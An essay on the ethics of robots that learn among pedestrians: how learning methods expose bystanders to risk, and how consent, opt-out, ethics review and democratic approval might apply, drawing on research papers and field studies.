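# Consent and the interests of bystanders when robots learn in shared human spaces

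## How robots learn among people, and who the bystanders are

A learning robot changes its behaviour based on data from its own operation. The change may happen on the machine while it works, or weeks later, when engineers retrain its software on what it recorded. Sidewalk delivery robots learn this way, and the humanoid machines that companies hope to sell to households will probably have to, because nobody can write rules in advance for every stroller, dog leash and half-open door. Gathering the data puts robots among people who have no part in the project, such as commuters and neighbours. The robot makers' obligations to these people depend a good deal on how the learning works.

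### Policy, reward and exploration

A hypothetical 40 kg delivery robot drives along the sidewalk at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. It can already find its way to a customer's door, but it is still learning how closely it can pass people. If it keeps two metres away from everybody, it will get stuck behind pedestrians at lunch hour. If it passes too close, it will frighten or hit someone. Real systems use every part of what follows.

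Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Camera images and a position go in, and a speed and a direction come out. Nobody writes the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, which Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, describe as trial and error with feedback from the surroundings, a training program adjusts the network so that it collects more reward over time. The reward is a number that engineers attach to outcomes. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation*, used a simple one for a small wheeled robot. Write *d* for the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person. At each time step the robot then receives:

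- −0.25 if it collides with someone (*d* falls below zero)
- 0.125 × (*d* − 0.2) if the gap is smaller than 0.2 m
- 1 if it reaches its goal
- 0 in every other case

Under this formula, the delivery robot loses 0.0125 for each time step it spends 10 cm from somebody, an eightieth of its reward for arriving. The penalty for a collision is a quarter of that reward. Passing at 25 cm carries no penalty, however much the person minds. Other engineers choose different values. In *SELFI*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024) deducted 0.3 for a collision and 0.1 for coming within half a metre of a person, measured from the robot's edge, and did not tune those values. Someone always has to decide how much a stranger's comfort counts against a faster trip, and so far engineers have made that decision rather than the strangers themselves.

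Exploration means choosing an action whose result is uncertain in order to learn from it. A robot that only repeats what has worked so far will never learn whether 60 cm is enough room when passing someone. Robots usually explore in a crude way, as in *SELFI*, where the robot computes the movement it currently rates best and then adds random noise to it. On the sidewalk, such a robot would pass some people a little closer than its current best guess and others a little wider, and the outcomes would shape the next version of its policy.

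### Once round the loop

Learning robots repeat a cycle of sensing, acting, recording, updating and redeployment. The robot that Hirose and colleagues trained in indoor spaces with pedestrians is a good example because its cycle is so short.

A panoramic camera sees all around the robot, including people behind it. An onboard computer runs the policy three times a second. At that rate, the delivery robot at full speed would travel half a metre between decisions. The policy proposes a sequence of eight actions, and the robot carries out the first, with noise added. A bumper registers collisions, while software estimates the distance to the nearest pedestrian from the images. The robot sends the data to a workstation, which trains the network on half new data and half data from an older dataset to keep it from fitting too closely to the last few minutes. About once a minute, the workstation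 sends back new network weights, which change the policy slightly. Someone who crossed the robot's path twice, ten minutes apart, would therefore meet two policies separated by about ten updates. Training lasts two hours at most.

In other systems the same loop takes weeks, or a human driver chooses the actions. These differences matter to the people nearby, and we can use them to divide robot learning into three kinds: recording data for later training, retraining a fleet on its logs, and learning by trial and error on the spot.

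### Recording for later training

Here the robot acts first and learns later. Typically a person drives it by teleoperation, which means controlling it remotely through its own sensors. The robot stores video and movement data, and engineers later train a policy to imitate the driver. For *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 3,040 one-minute clips, about 50 hours, that Coco Robotics' delivery robots had recorded on sidewalks in several US cities.

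The clips contained few mistakes, and a policy trained without examples of mistakes cannot recover from them. The researchers therefore altered the footage on a computer so that the robot seemed to have drifted off course, and paired each altered clip with the correct way back. No pedestrian had to dodge a drifting robot to produce these examples. In a small outdoor test, where a pedestrian crossed the robot's path twice on each route, the trained policy avoided the pedestrian 76% of the time. An earlier model retrained on the same clips did so 29% of the time.

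Recording can still be intrusive. For *SACSoN* (2023), a robot drove itself around five occupied offices for more than 75 hours and had over 4,000 encounters with people. To develop a policy that would disturb people less, the researchers gave the robot an objective that encouraged encounters. The office workers put up with these extra encounters for the possible benefit of other people later.

Much of the recording for home robots currently happens without a robot. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, a 2026 CNN report by Yang, describes a company, Micro1, that pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to wear head-mounted cameras and film themselves cooking, cleaning and looking after pets. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. The contractors have agreed to this, but the people they live with may be recorded without agreeing if they walk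 through the shot.

### Retraining a fleet on its logs

In this kind of learning, robots run the current policy, send back data on what happened, and receive a better policy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, did this with 16 two-armed robots that restocked grocery shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. Over four hours, the fleet produced roughly 60 robot-hours of experience, including failures and moments when a human took over. A central computer used this data to update one shared policy, which it sent to the robots every 50 training steps. On the long tasks, the average score rose from 0.79 for the policy trained only on older data to 0.91.

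*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the same idea with up to 96 robots. When one robot failed, the system searched the whole fleet's successful runs for moments that resembled what happened just before the failure, and trained more heavily on what the successful robots did next. The success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Operators judged each attempt and reset the scene afterwards, which is close to impossible on a street corner.

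Street fleets use a looser version of this approach. According to NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*, Serve's sidewalk delivery robots log about a million miles of data a month, which the company uses to improve robot learning, maps and navigation. *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, by Coco's chief AI scientist (Zhou, 2025), describes training a navigation model on video from Coco's fleet. Coco is also developing software that learns each time a remote operator steps in. Zhou's stated aim is for every delivery to contribute to the fleet's learning, which means that everyone the robots pass also contributes a little.

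### Trial and error on the spot

The documented systems that explore around people in the place where the robot works are research systems. The clearest case is *SELFI*, whose robot moved aside earlier for oncoming pedestrians after at most two hours of practice. In controlled tests it spent about 8 seconds inside people's close personal distance, compared with 18 seconds for the best competing method. By the fifteenth training lap, human helpers rarely had to intervene. *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild* (Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine, 2025) describes LiReN, a later navigation model that keeps improving from its own data in open-world settings while it carries out its trips.

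For a passer-by, the important distinction is whether the robot deliberately varies its behaviour near them to find something out. Update speed does not distinguish this kind of learning, because the grocery robots and the *SELFI* robot both received a new policy every 50 training steps.

Suppose the delivery robot meets a man carrying shopping. If the company is only recording, a remote driver steers past him at whatever distance the driver thinks decent, and the robot films him. If the company retrains its fleet on logs, the robot passes him at the distance set by its current policy, say 80 cm. Logs from the whole fleet may later suggest that closer passes go smoothly, and the following week's pedestrians are then the first to encounter a policy that leaves 60 cm. If the robot learns by trial and error on the spot, it tries the 60 cm pass on him.

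### Why leave the simulator

Most exploration still happens in controlled spaces or in simulation, meaning a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. Coco's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated cities, and Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries* describes the company's AI practising among computer-generated pedestrians and vehicles before it leaves the warehouse. Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics told Yang that humanoid robots mostly work in factories and similar places. Exploration is mostly kept to such settings because, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, failure does no damage in simulation, whereas a real robot can break itself or hit what is around it. They trained real robot arms by trial and error, but did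 so at a bench, on jobs such as plugging in a USB connector.

Simulated pedestrians are limited to the behavior their programmers expect. Walking habits and social conventions differ from place to place, and Nagahisa and colleagues argue that simulation cannot easily cover them all, although they used virtual pedestrians for their own learning runs. Real places also contain things that nobody thought to model. The *SELFI* robot learned on site to steer around small transparent objects and uneven mats, which its earlier training had not taught it to do. Homes are probably harder to simulate because furniture, appliances and people keep moving.

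How much of this learning requires live practice among strangers is an open question, and the amount may be falling. Zhou describes using the fleet's video to rebuild real streets in three dimensions, so that robots can make their mistakes in simulation. A good enough simulation would spare pedestrians much of the robots' exploration, even without better algorithms for limiting risk, but it would also require a lot more footage of their streets.

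### Who counts as a bystander

*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) uses the term "Incidentally Copresent Persons" for passers-by, observers and others who happen to share a space with a robot without actively using it. *Walking with Robots* (2026) treats the term as another name for bystanders. Both papers define the group by who is present, but for learning robots it makes more sense to define it by who is affected. A bystander, then, is a person affected by a robot's learning who is neither its owner, user, customer or operator nor an enrolled research participant. This includes a woman whose face stays in a training set after she has gone home, and a man whose flowerpot the robot knocks over while he is at the office.

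Unlike a bystander, the other people around a robot all have some dealing with it or its maker. The owner bought it, the user gives it tasks, the customer ordered lunch, and the operator is paid to watch through its cameras. A research participant has been told what the study involves and has agreed to it. A person's role can change from one encounter to the next. Someone who orders noodles at noon is a customer when the robot reaches her front door, but she is a bystander at five when a robot carrying someone else's dinner squeezes past her.

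Hirose and colleagues recruited twelve participants, a mix of students, visiting scholars and staff members, to walk near the robot and rate how polite its behavior was. Anyone else who came by was a bystander, because being near an experiment does not make someone a participant in it. The researchers consulted their university's committee for the protection of human subjects, which decided that the study did not meet the federal definition of research with human subjects.

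Many bystanders do not know there is anything to object to. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) reports a field study of a street robot in which, for much of the deployment, most passers-by did not notice the robot. Researchers use the term "Existence Acceptance" for a passer-by's passive approval of a robot's presence. That approval can hardly be read as agreement to help train the robot, and people who never noticed the robot have not given even passive approval.

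Bystanders have four interests at stake:

- **Bodily safety.** Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, trace accidental harm to badly specified goals, hardware faults and behaviour that nobody anticipated. Forty kilograms at walking pace could knock over a small child.
- **Privacy.** A robot carries its cameras to places that fixed cameras do not reach, and Perlo and colleagues warn that its recordings may feed future training without the informed consent of the people in them.
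- **Property and free passage.** A robot can scrape a parked bicycle, or just be in the way. In some of the *SELFI* tests, pedestrians got stuck in front of or behind a robot that was running a competing policy.
- **A say in the matter.** This covers whether a trial happens on a given street at all, and also choices as technical as the price the reward formula puts on passing too close.

A measure that protects one of these interests may do nothing for another. A robot that records while a careful person drives it remotely adds little physical danger but collects a great deal of video. In the method of Nagahisa and colleagues, by contrast, the robot senses people with a laser scanner, learns on board from each moment as it happens, and stores no past data for training. A delivery robot built that way would hold very little information about the people it passed, but it would still experiment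 with how close it could get to them.

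## Whether people may be put at risk without agreeing

Doctors and medical researchers routinely ask people for informed consent before doing anything that might hurt them. Informed consent means that a person agrees voluntarily after learning the purpose, the risks and their right to refuse. A company that wants its robots to practise on a busy sidewalk cannot ask everyone who walks past. Philosophers and bioethicists have suggested alternatives, but they disagree about which of them, if any, is good enough.

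### What informed consent protects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as a condition of legitimacy. Roughly, nobody may intervene substantially in a competent adult's body or private sphere without her agreement, even to help her. The entry examines seven reasons for such a rule and finds problems with all of them.

The simplest reason to require consent is protection, since people usually guard their own interests better than an ambitious researcher would. But the rule also covers a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and may die, so protection cannot be the only reason. Respect for autonomy, meaning a person's government of her own life, explains that case better. It does not easily explain why a doctor who examines a man's testicles without permission does something far worse than a doctor who studies a mole on his cheek from across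 the desk, since both interfere about equally with his plans. Personal integrity, the special relation people have to their own bodies, accounts for the difference. Self-ownership makes even harmless touching a trespass, but does not explain why the doctor must also disclose the risks. The remaining reasons are that consent guards against deceit and exploitation, maintains public trust in medicine, and prevents domination, meaning one person's arbitrary power over another.

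When a pedestrian meets a delivery robot, some of these interests are fully at stake and others hardly at all. A robot that passes at 60 cm touches nobody, so bodily integrity is barely at stake unless there is a collision. The interest in protection clearly matters, and so does the interest in not being subject to arbitrary power, because the company alone decides how close the robot may come. Anyone who proposes a substitute for consent should say which of these interests it serves.

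### Nobody can list the people affected

Asking passers-by for consent is difficult in practice, and Mollen (2025) bases an argument on this difficulty in *Prototype Ethics*. Researchers have duties to the particular people their work involves, and they can carry out many of these duties only if they know who those people are. In an open setting such as a street, they cannot know, so they cannot carry out those duties. Mollen calls this the identification problem. The main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in March 2018 as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. Neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the experiment, but even a conscientious company could not have known in advance who would cross that road.

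Earlier writers had noticed that this rules out individual consent. Mollen adds that many other protections fail too. People cannot withdraw from a trial they do not know they are in, and a company cannot delete a stranger's data if it does not know which data are theirs. It cannot explain the trial to people afterwards, or keep frail people and children out of it. If somebody gets hurt, the company may not know whom to compensate, and the injured person may not know whom to blame. Weighing the risks against the benefits is also guesswork when nobody knows who is at risk.

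People hit by delivery robots can still be compensated, because someone who is knocked down can usually read the company's name off the robot's side. A woman with a walker who stops going out at lunchtime to avoid the robots is much less likely to be compensated. The company could try to identify everybody by running face recognition on the robot's video, but that would create a worse problem than leaving some people unidentified.

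How easily people can be asked for consent also depends on the setting. Mollen points out that Facebook could control whose news feeds it altered in a 2012 experiment on users' moods, and that Amazon knows who has access to the warehouses where it tested a robot called Digit. Dutch police who tried out crowd-monitoring technology on a nightlife street in Eindhoven had no list of the people who would be there. A robot that learns in an office is closer to the Amazon case, so its makers have less excuse for not asking for consent.

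Mollen allows that a trial on a street could be justified even if it violates the norms of research ethics, since other considerations can outweigh them. But a company would need a good reason for setting aside each protection that fails, and the reasons would have to be compatible with one another. Mollen cites the political scientists Hatemi and McDermott, who think the difficulty of getting consent excuses very little. They argue that anyone able to manipulate millions of people can also ask them, by radio, billboard or phone alert. Such announcements would at least inform people, but would not by themselves obtain consent.

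### Losing the plain sidewalk

Even if everybody knew about the trial, they would still face what Mollen calls coupling, in which two options that people could once choose separately come only as a pair. On the Eindhoven street, researchers installed colored lights that were supposed to calm aggressive crowds. People had been able to go out there without joining a lighting experiment, but during the two-year test they could refuse to take part only by staying away.

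Many things people want come with a condition, as when a driver has to pay a toll to use a road. Mollen answers that drivers know about the toll, and that nobody loses a free trip when a road has charged a toll since it opened. Mollen accepts that people do lose something when a free road becomes a toll road, and that this raises the same kind of question. Sidewalks are like the free road, because people were using them long before robots began learning there.

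How much the coupling matters depends partly on what the experiment does to people and what they give up by avoiding it. Someone with a choice of lunch spots loses little by taking another street, but someone who lives there, or who uses a wheelchair and has only one route with lowered curbs, loses a great deal. Mollen also asks how much control people have over the arrangement. Robots can offer more control than colored lights, which shine on everybody, because a robot can treat each person differently. An engineer could make it keep a wide distance from anyone who waves it away, which would separate the two options again for everyone who knows about the wave.

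### Sixteen conditions in place of a signature

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, gives up on individual consent as the test for new technology. Finding everybody is hard enough, but there are two further problems. If everyone has to agree, each person has a veto, however much the rest of society would gain. And nobody can disclose risks that nobody knows yet. For van de Poel, introducing a technology with which people have little experience is a social experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, because surprises are likely even after careful forecasting. What matters is how to run the experiment responsibly. Van de Poel's answer is a list of sixteen conditions, which come from four principles of medical ethics:

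- To avoid harm, the people running the experiment first use up other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They monitor the trial without neglecting privacy, stand ready to change or stop it, and contain the risks as far as they reasonably can. They scale up deliberately, stay flexible enough to avoid getting locked into the technology, and do not undermine society's ability to recover from surprises.
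- To do some good, they need a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities.
- To respect autonomy, they inform the people affected, get approval from a democratically legitimate body, give those people influence over the experiment, and let them withdraw.
- To be just, they keep vulnerable people out, or give them extra protection or a particular benefit. They distribute dangers and benefits fairly, and they reverse any harm or pay compensation for it.

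Collective approval thus replaces individual consent. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own good, and relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice to prevent this. But the identification problem threatens protections such as withdrawal and compensation, so the few are less safe on an actual street than the list of conditions suggests.

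The demand to exhaust other ways of learning is a serious one for robot makers, because simulators and test benches exist and keep improving. A company would have to explain what its robots can learn only among strangers, and lower cost would not be much of an explanation. A learning robot's policy also keeps changing, so miles driven under last month's policy are only partial evidence about this month's. This weakens a reply the company might make, that its robots are no longer experimental because sidewalk fleets already cover so many miles. A robot that is trying out passes at 60 cm, for example, has almost by definition little experience of them.

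### Used, or merely nearby?

Some bioethicists think that bystanders have a weaker claim to be asked for consent than research participants do. Researchers use participants and could not do the study without them. Bystanders may face similar risks, but the study gains nothing from their presence. Any harm to them is a side effect, which these bioethicists argue is easier to justify without consent than harm to people who are being used.

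*Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* distinguishes using a victim from harming one as a side effect by imagining that the victim escapes. A surgeon plans to kill one patient and give the organs to five others. If the patient escapes, the plan fails, so the surgeon was using the patient. Someone else diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. If that one person gets off the track in time, the five still survive, so the person at the switch was not using anyone. Bystanders to medical trials are usually in the position of the person on the track, since researchers lose nothing if, for example, the neighbor of a volunteer infected with Zika moves to another city.

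Ordinary people also distinguish between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect, though not overwhelmingly. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports results for a trolley story in which something heavy on a side track saves five people. People judged it impermissible to divert the trolley 52% of the time when the heavy thing was a man, and 38% of the time when it was an object with a man standing in front of it. The paper calls the distinction subtle because whoever diverts the trolley can foresee the death of the man in front, so it is easy to see his death as part of the plan.

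If the man with the shopping crosses the road before the delivery robot reaches him, a robot learning by trial and error on the spot cannot find out about the 60 cm gap, because its reward formula depends on the distance to the nearest person. The robot can try again with the next pedestrian, but this does little to defend the company. It is still using whichever person the robot learns from, just as a surgeon who would accept anybody's organs is still using the patient he takes them from.

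Defenders of the side-effect argument can reasonably reply that learning from people's reactions is often harmless. A shopkeeper who notices which window display makes people stop is using them in a sense, and nobody minds. On this view, consent matters when the use harms or endangers someone. The robot learns from the man stepping aside, and its engineers would prefer that it never hurt anyone.

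Whether this reply works depends on how the robot learns. If the company is only recording, it uses the man's image and movements, which may be objectionable on privacy grounds but adds no physical risk. If the company retrains its fleet on logs, the robot passes him as it would on any delivery, and engineers use his reaction later. The risk comes from delivering lunch, not from the learning that follows. But if the company releases a closer-passing policy mainly to collect data on it, the risk can no longer be separated from the learning.

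When the robot explores on the spot, it passes closer to the man than the distance it currently estimates to be best, so that the outcome can improve its policy. The company is putting him at extra risk in order to learn from him, as researchers do with participants, except that nobody has enrolled him. The side-effect argument does not cover this case, though it does cover a cyclist who has to brake when the man steps off the curb and the owner of a flowerpot that the robot knocks over. Neither contributes to the training, and the company would lose nothing if they were somewhere else.

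### Driving, lives saved and fair exchange

Ethical theories cover harming people in detail but give little guidance on exposing them to a risk of harm, as *Does benefit justify research with children?* observes. A ban on imposing any risk without consent is too strict. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that every driver imposes a tiny risk of death on each pedestrian, and no pedestrian has a right to be asked. Giving everyone a veto would also be impossible. Suppose that driving slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse onto the neighbor downstairs. If the pedestrian and the neighbor both refuse, the driver has no permissible option.

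The comparison with driving is a good reply to anyone who thinks a robot must never put a stranger at risk. A 40 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s has 45 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000. People who accept the risk from cars can hardly object to the robot solely because of how dangerous it is.

Bystanders can object to what the robot is doing, however. A robot that explores is less like an ordinary driver than like one who passes some cyclists at a metre and others at half a metre to see which of them wobble. Learner drivers are a fairer comparison. They practise among strangers who never agreed to it, and society lets them because it needs experienced drivers. But they have an instructor beside them, who does not want them to experiment with cyclists either.

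Driving is also a low standard for acceptable risk. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, philosophers have mostly assumed that the risk of driving is permissible and have rarely examined whether it is, even though crashes are the leading cause of death among children, teenagers and young adults.

That death toll is also the basis of an argument for testing. *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (Berkey, 2020) describes wide agreement that self-driving vehicles will significantly reduce deaths and injuries on the road. If this is right, each year of delay leads to more deaths, and a few injuries during testing may be justified. The argument is strong because people who die in crashes did not consent to them either.

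Mollen draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes two principles for weighing risks. Under the collective principle, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits to everyone outweigh the total risks. Its weakness is that it is based only on totals. Under the individual principle, the benefits must outweigh the risks for each person.

A trial can prevent falls overall and still leave some people worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trial-and-error learning causes one extra fall for every 100,000 times a robot passes somebody, and that the trial involves 200,000 passes, which makes two extra falls. The finished policy then prevents one fall per million passes over the next 50 million, or 50 falls. Collectively, that is an easy choice. A local resident who meets the robots 20 times during the trial and 500 times afterwards also benefits, because the trial adds a risk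 of 1 in 5,000 and the finished policy later reduces the risk by 1 in 2,000. A tourist who meets a robot once during the trial takes a risk of 1 in 100,000 and gets no benefit. A whole town is in the same position if the company tests its robots there and then launches them somewhere else.

The argument that self-driving cars could save lives does not automatically extend to delivery robots, which are mainly meant to make deliveries cheaper or faster. A company that wants to make that argument would need separate evidence that its robots save lives. Even someone who cares only about total well-being may want to require consent. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* suggests that letting people refuse may follow the rules that produce the most well-being in the long run, even when it produces less in a particular case.

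The idea of a fair exchange of risks focuses more on the individual. It treats a risk as acceptable if it belongs to a system in which people impose similar small risks on one another, and if the person at risk benefits from the system as a whole. Nobody benefits from a near miss with a particular driver, but most people drive, ride in cars or buy things that arrived by truck. Sidewalk robots do not fit this very well yet. Regular customers get deliveries in return for the risk, but a retired man who cooks his own lunch bears it for other people's benefit and imposes no similar risk on them.

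### Who has the power, and who gives permission

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of Google's self-driving taxis, threw rocks at them and waved guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a resident's ten-year-old son. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) begins with this case. Maheshwari and Nyholm object to a relationship in which some people have unchecked power to impose risks and others are vulnerable to their decisions, whatever the size of the risk. A company could run a very safe trial and still dominate a neighborhood if it could make the trial more dangerous without answering to anyone.

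This view explains a problem that accident figures don't measure. A delivery company can change the penalty its robots receive for passing close to people overnight, and the people on the sidewalk can't find out, let alone object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view in medicine. Close supervision can prevent doctors from using their power arbitrarily, yet most people think that doctors must still ask for consent. On a street, the view's reliance on supervision may be an advantage, because a robot company can be supervised even when it can't ask every pedestrian.

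The community is the obvious candidate for supervisor. Steel agrees that communities have a right to decide what goes on in their streets and playgrounds, but thinks that in a democracy they already do so through law, so researchers who follow the law have the community's permission. Consulting the neighbors can still make a study better or more respectful, but Steel thinks it is morally necessary only in unusual cases, such as when a government plainly does not represent the people affected. If every imperfection in a democracy removed its authority to permit research, it would also remove its authority over zoning, traffic and food safety.

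Steel is writing about medical research, and the argument is less convincing where lawmakers have never considered the activity. A council that allowed delivery robots may have assumed that their driving behavior would stay fixed. Steel would probably answer that the council can change its rules at any time. Van de Poel goes further and requires a democratic body to approve the experiment itself. A testing permit that described the robots' exploration could meet this requirement, but a law that didn't mention it could not.

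### A special review for bystander risk

Medical research has no settled answer that robot makers could adopt. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* found that some guidelines and scholarship hardly consider bystanders, while others give them more protection than participants. The most concrete proposal for resolving this is a new kind of review, described in *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). It followed a 2016 plan to infect healthy volunteers with Zika, a virus they might have passed on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. An expert panel concluded that the trial did not have enough value to justify it at the time, and members of the panel later published the proposal.

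Existing ethics boards protect the people in a study, but Shah complained in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for the people outside it. Under the proposal, the agencies that fund research would look for two warning signs: a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and a contentious risk combined with a social value that depends heavily on circumstances. They would send such studies to a small group from a national pool of ethicists, policy experts, clinicians, patient representatives and scientists. The group would publish its opinion on whether the trial was worth doing and what precautions it needed.

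Robot research has the same gap. Because the *SELFI* study did not count as research with human subjects, no ethics board was responsible for protecting its passers-by. The proposal would need a different enforcer, though, because a funding agency can't put pressure on a company that pays for its own robots by withholding a grant. A city that controls access to its sidewalks would have more leverage.

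Researchers can also try to avoid the question of consent by removing the risk. According to a report on the Zika trials that Steel quotes, risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to near zero. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes how they might do this, using strict biosafety and isolating volunteers while they are contagious. This puts a heavy burden on the volunteers. For a robot, the burden would fall on the company, because a machine that crawls whenever anyone is near poses little danger but learns little about passing people at normal speed.

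### What the company may do to the man with the shopping

Suppose the delivery company wants to spend ten weeks on a crowded lunch street, letting its robots try passing pedestrians at distances between 60 and 80 cm. A strict consent rule forbids this. A good reason to reject the rule is that it also forbids ordinary deliveries, since even a fully trained robot may bump into somebody.

On the side-effect view, as far as physical risk is concerned, the company may record the man or retrain on its logs without his consent, but it may not try the 60 cm pass on him. It could hire people to walk past its robots in a closed-off street, pay them for the near misses, and use only the resulting policy around the lunch crowd. It would learn less about dogs and about people looking at their phones, but this seems an acceptable loss.

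Van de Poel would let the company's robot explore among the public, provided that it could not learn the same things from simulation and hired walkers. The trial would start with one robot on one block, after the city council had approved it, and the people who use the street would have some influence over when it stopped. Steel would ask only whether the trial is legal, unless the local government was badly failing the people on that street. On Mollen's analysis, the choice of street matters, because an equally good sidewalk across the road gives people a real alternative to walking near the robot.

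If the trial has to be justified by lives saved, the company has a weak case, because letting robots pass closer to people wouldn't prevent any deaths. If it has to be justified as a fair exchange, it is easier to defend outside an office building whose workers order from the robots every day than outside a nursing home whose residents never do. For Maheshwari and Nyholm, much would depend on who can change limits such as the 60 cm minimum. If the council sets that minimum, sees the incident reports and can halt the trial, the company no longer has unchecked power over the man, even though the robot passes as close to him as before.

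In a review like the one Shah and colleagues propose, the reviewers would probably not spend long on him, because he is an adult who can see a knee-high machine coming and step out of its way. They would worry more about a blind woman walking behind him, or a toddler who has just let go of a parent's hand, and might tell the company to keep its robots two metres away from both.

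## How notice, opt-out and waivers of consent work in practice

For years, researchers putting robots among pedestrians have had to decide whom to ask for consent and when. In the United States, university researchers usually start from the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people in research.

### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a document from the US health department, research means a systematic investigation, testing included, whose purpose is generalizable knowledge. A living person becomes a human subject in either of two ways:

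- An investigator gets information about her through an intervention or an interaction, and uses or studies it. Changing her surroundings for research purposes is an intervention. Communicating with her is an interaction.
- An investigator gets or uses private information and can readily tell that it is hers. Her behavior is private in this sense only where she can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording.

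Suppose a university lab with a federal grant runs the delivery robot. Filming the man with the shopping probably doesn't make him a human subject, because nobody on a busy sidewalk can expect to go unobserved. Trying the 60 cm pass on him looks more like an intervention, since the lab changes what happens around him to study the result. An ethics board could reply that the lab is gathering information about its robot rather than about him, and the *SELFI* study did fall outside the federal definition.

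A company that pays for tests of its own robot is usually outside the Common Rule, because no federal agency conducts, funds or regulates the work as research. The company can also argue that it wants a better product, not generalizable knowledge. So driving a robot past a bystander might need an ethics board's approval when a federally funded lab runs the robot, but not when a company does, although the bystander would notice no difference. State and local laws still apply, and the EU's AI Act requires consent for some real-world tests.

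### When a board can waive consent

Even when people are human subjects, an ethics board may let researchers study them without their consent. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* lists four conditions, in wording from before the rule's 2018 revision. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and researchers must give the subjects more information afterwards whenever appropriate.

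Minimal risk means the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests. City pedestrians deal with cars and bicycles every day, so a slow robot can meet this standard fairly easily. The standard also loosens as robots spread, because being bumped by one becomes part of daily life.

A study of two robotic trash barrels shows how a board applied such conditions. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes ten hours of trials in 2022 at Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan. Researchers sitting at the edge of the plaza secretly steered the barrels, which did not learn. A camera on each barrel recorded video and sound in all directions, and two more cameras, mostly unnoticed, filmed from the wall of a coffee shop.

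The university's board waived elements of informed consent because it found that the study met the first three conditions. The researchers put up no signs. After someone had interacted with a barrel, a team member asked for spoken consent to an interview and to the use of the footage. The researchers didn't ask for a signed form, because it would have been the only record linking that person to the study. They didn't ask passers-by for consent, because they considered those encounters trivial. The business district that manages the plaza gave written permission.

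In *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) say they avoided signs because flyers might attract people who came only to see the robots, or deter others from coming at all. This reason is a little awkward, because someone who reads a flyer and stays away has refused to take part. Researchers who study spontaneous reactions may have to accept this problem. A delivery company has a weaker reason to avoid signs, since its robots will have to get past people who know about them anyway.

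Asking for consent afterwards also favors people who like robots. Bu and colleagues identified 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups, and they acknowledge that people who disliked the barrels tended to leave or refuse. Even so, fourteen people raised privacy concerns. One man, whose consent was apparently never sought, asked passing pedestrians who was responsible for the robots. The people responsible were nearby, pretending not to be involved. He then pulled one of the robots over, and the researchers assume that he objected to surveillance.

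### Signs at an airport and a way round at a museum

*Walking with Robots* describes a study in which researchers filmed an airport's own cleaning robots for part of a working day. The researchers made themselves easy to spot by wearing signs with a camera symbol and the words "recording for research". One of the robots carried a similar sign when it had a camera on top. Neither the researchers' university nor the country required an ethics board's approval for this kind of research. The airport authority gave written permission, and the cleaning staff who accompanied the researchers consented. The researchers considered it infeasible to get individual consent from the hundreds of people walking past, but they moved the camera away from anyone who seemed uncomfortable. Nobody asked them about the recordings or asked to withdraw.

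A trial at a Japanese science museum went further, although it involved displays instead of robots. In *Visual-Motion-Induced Modulation of Pedestrian Trajectories Using Spatially Distributed Multi-Display Signage*, Mikawa, Fukiage and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving stripes on six tall screens would make people drift sideways as they walked. They used a notice-based opt-out, so visitors counted as having agreed to take part unless they avoided the trial or objected. Visitors came to a notice about the experiment and its data before they reached the screens, and could take another route beside them. They could also ask staff to delete the data from the time they passed.

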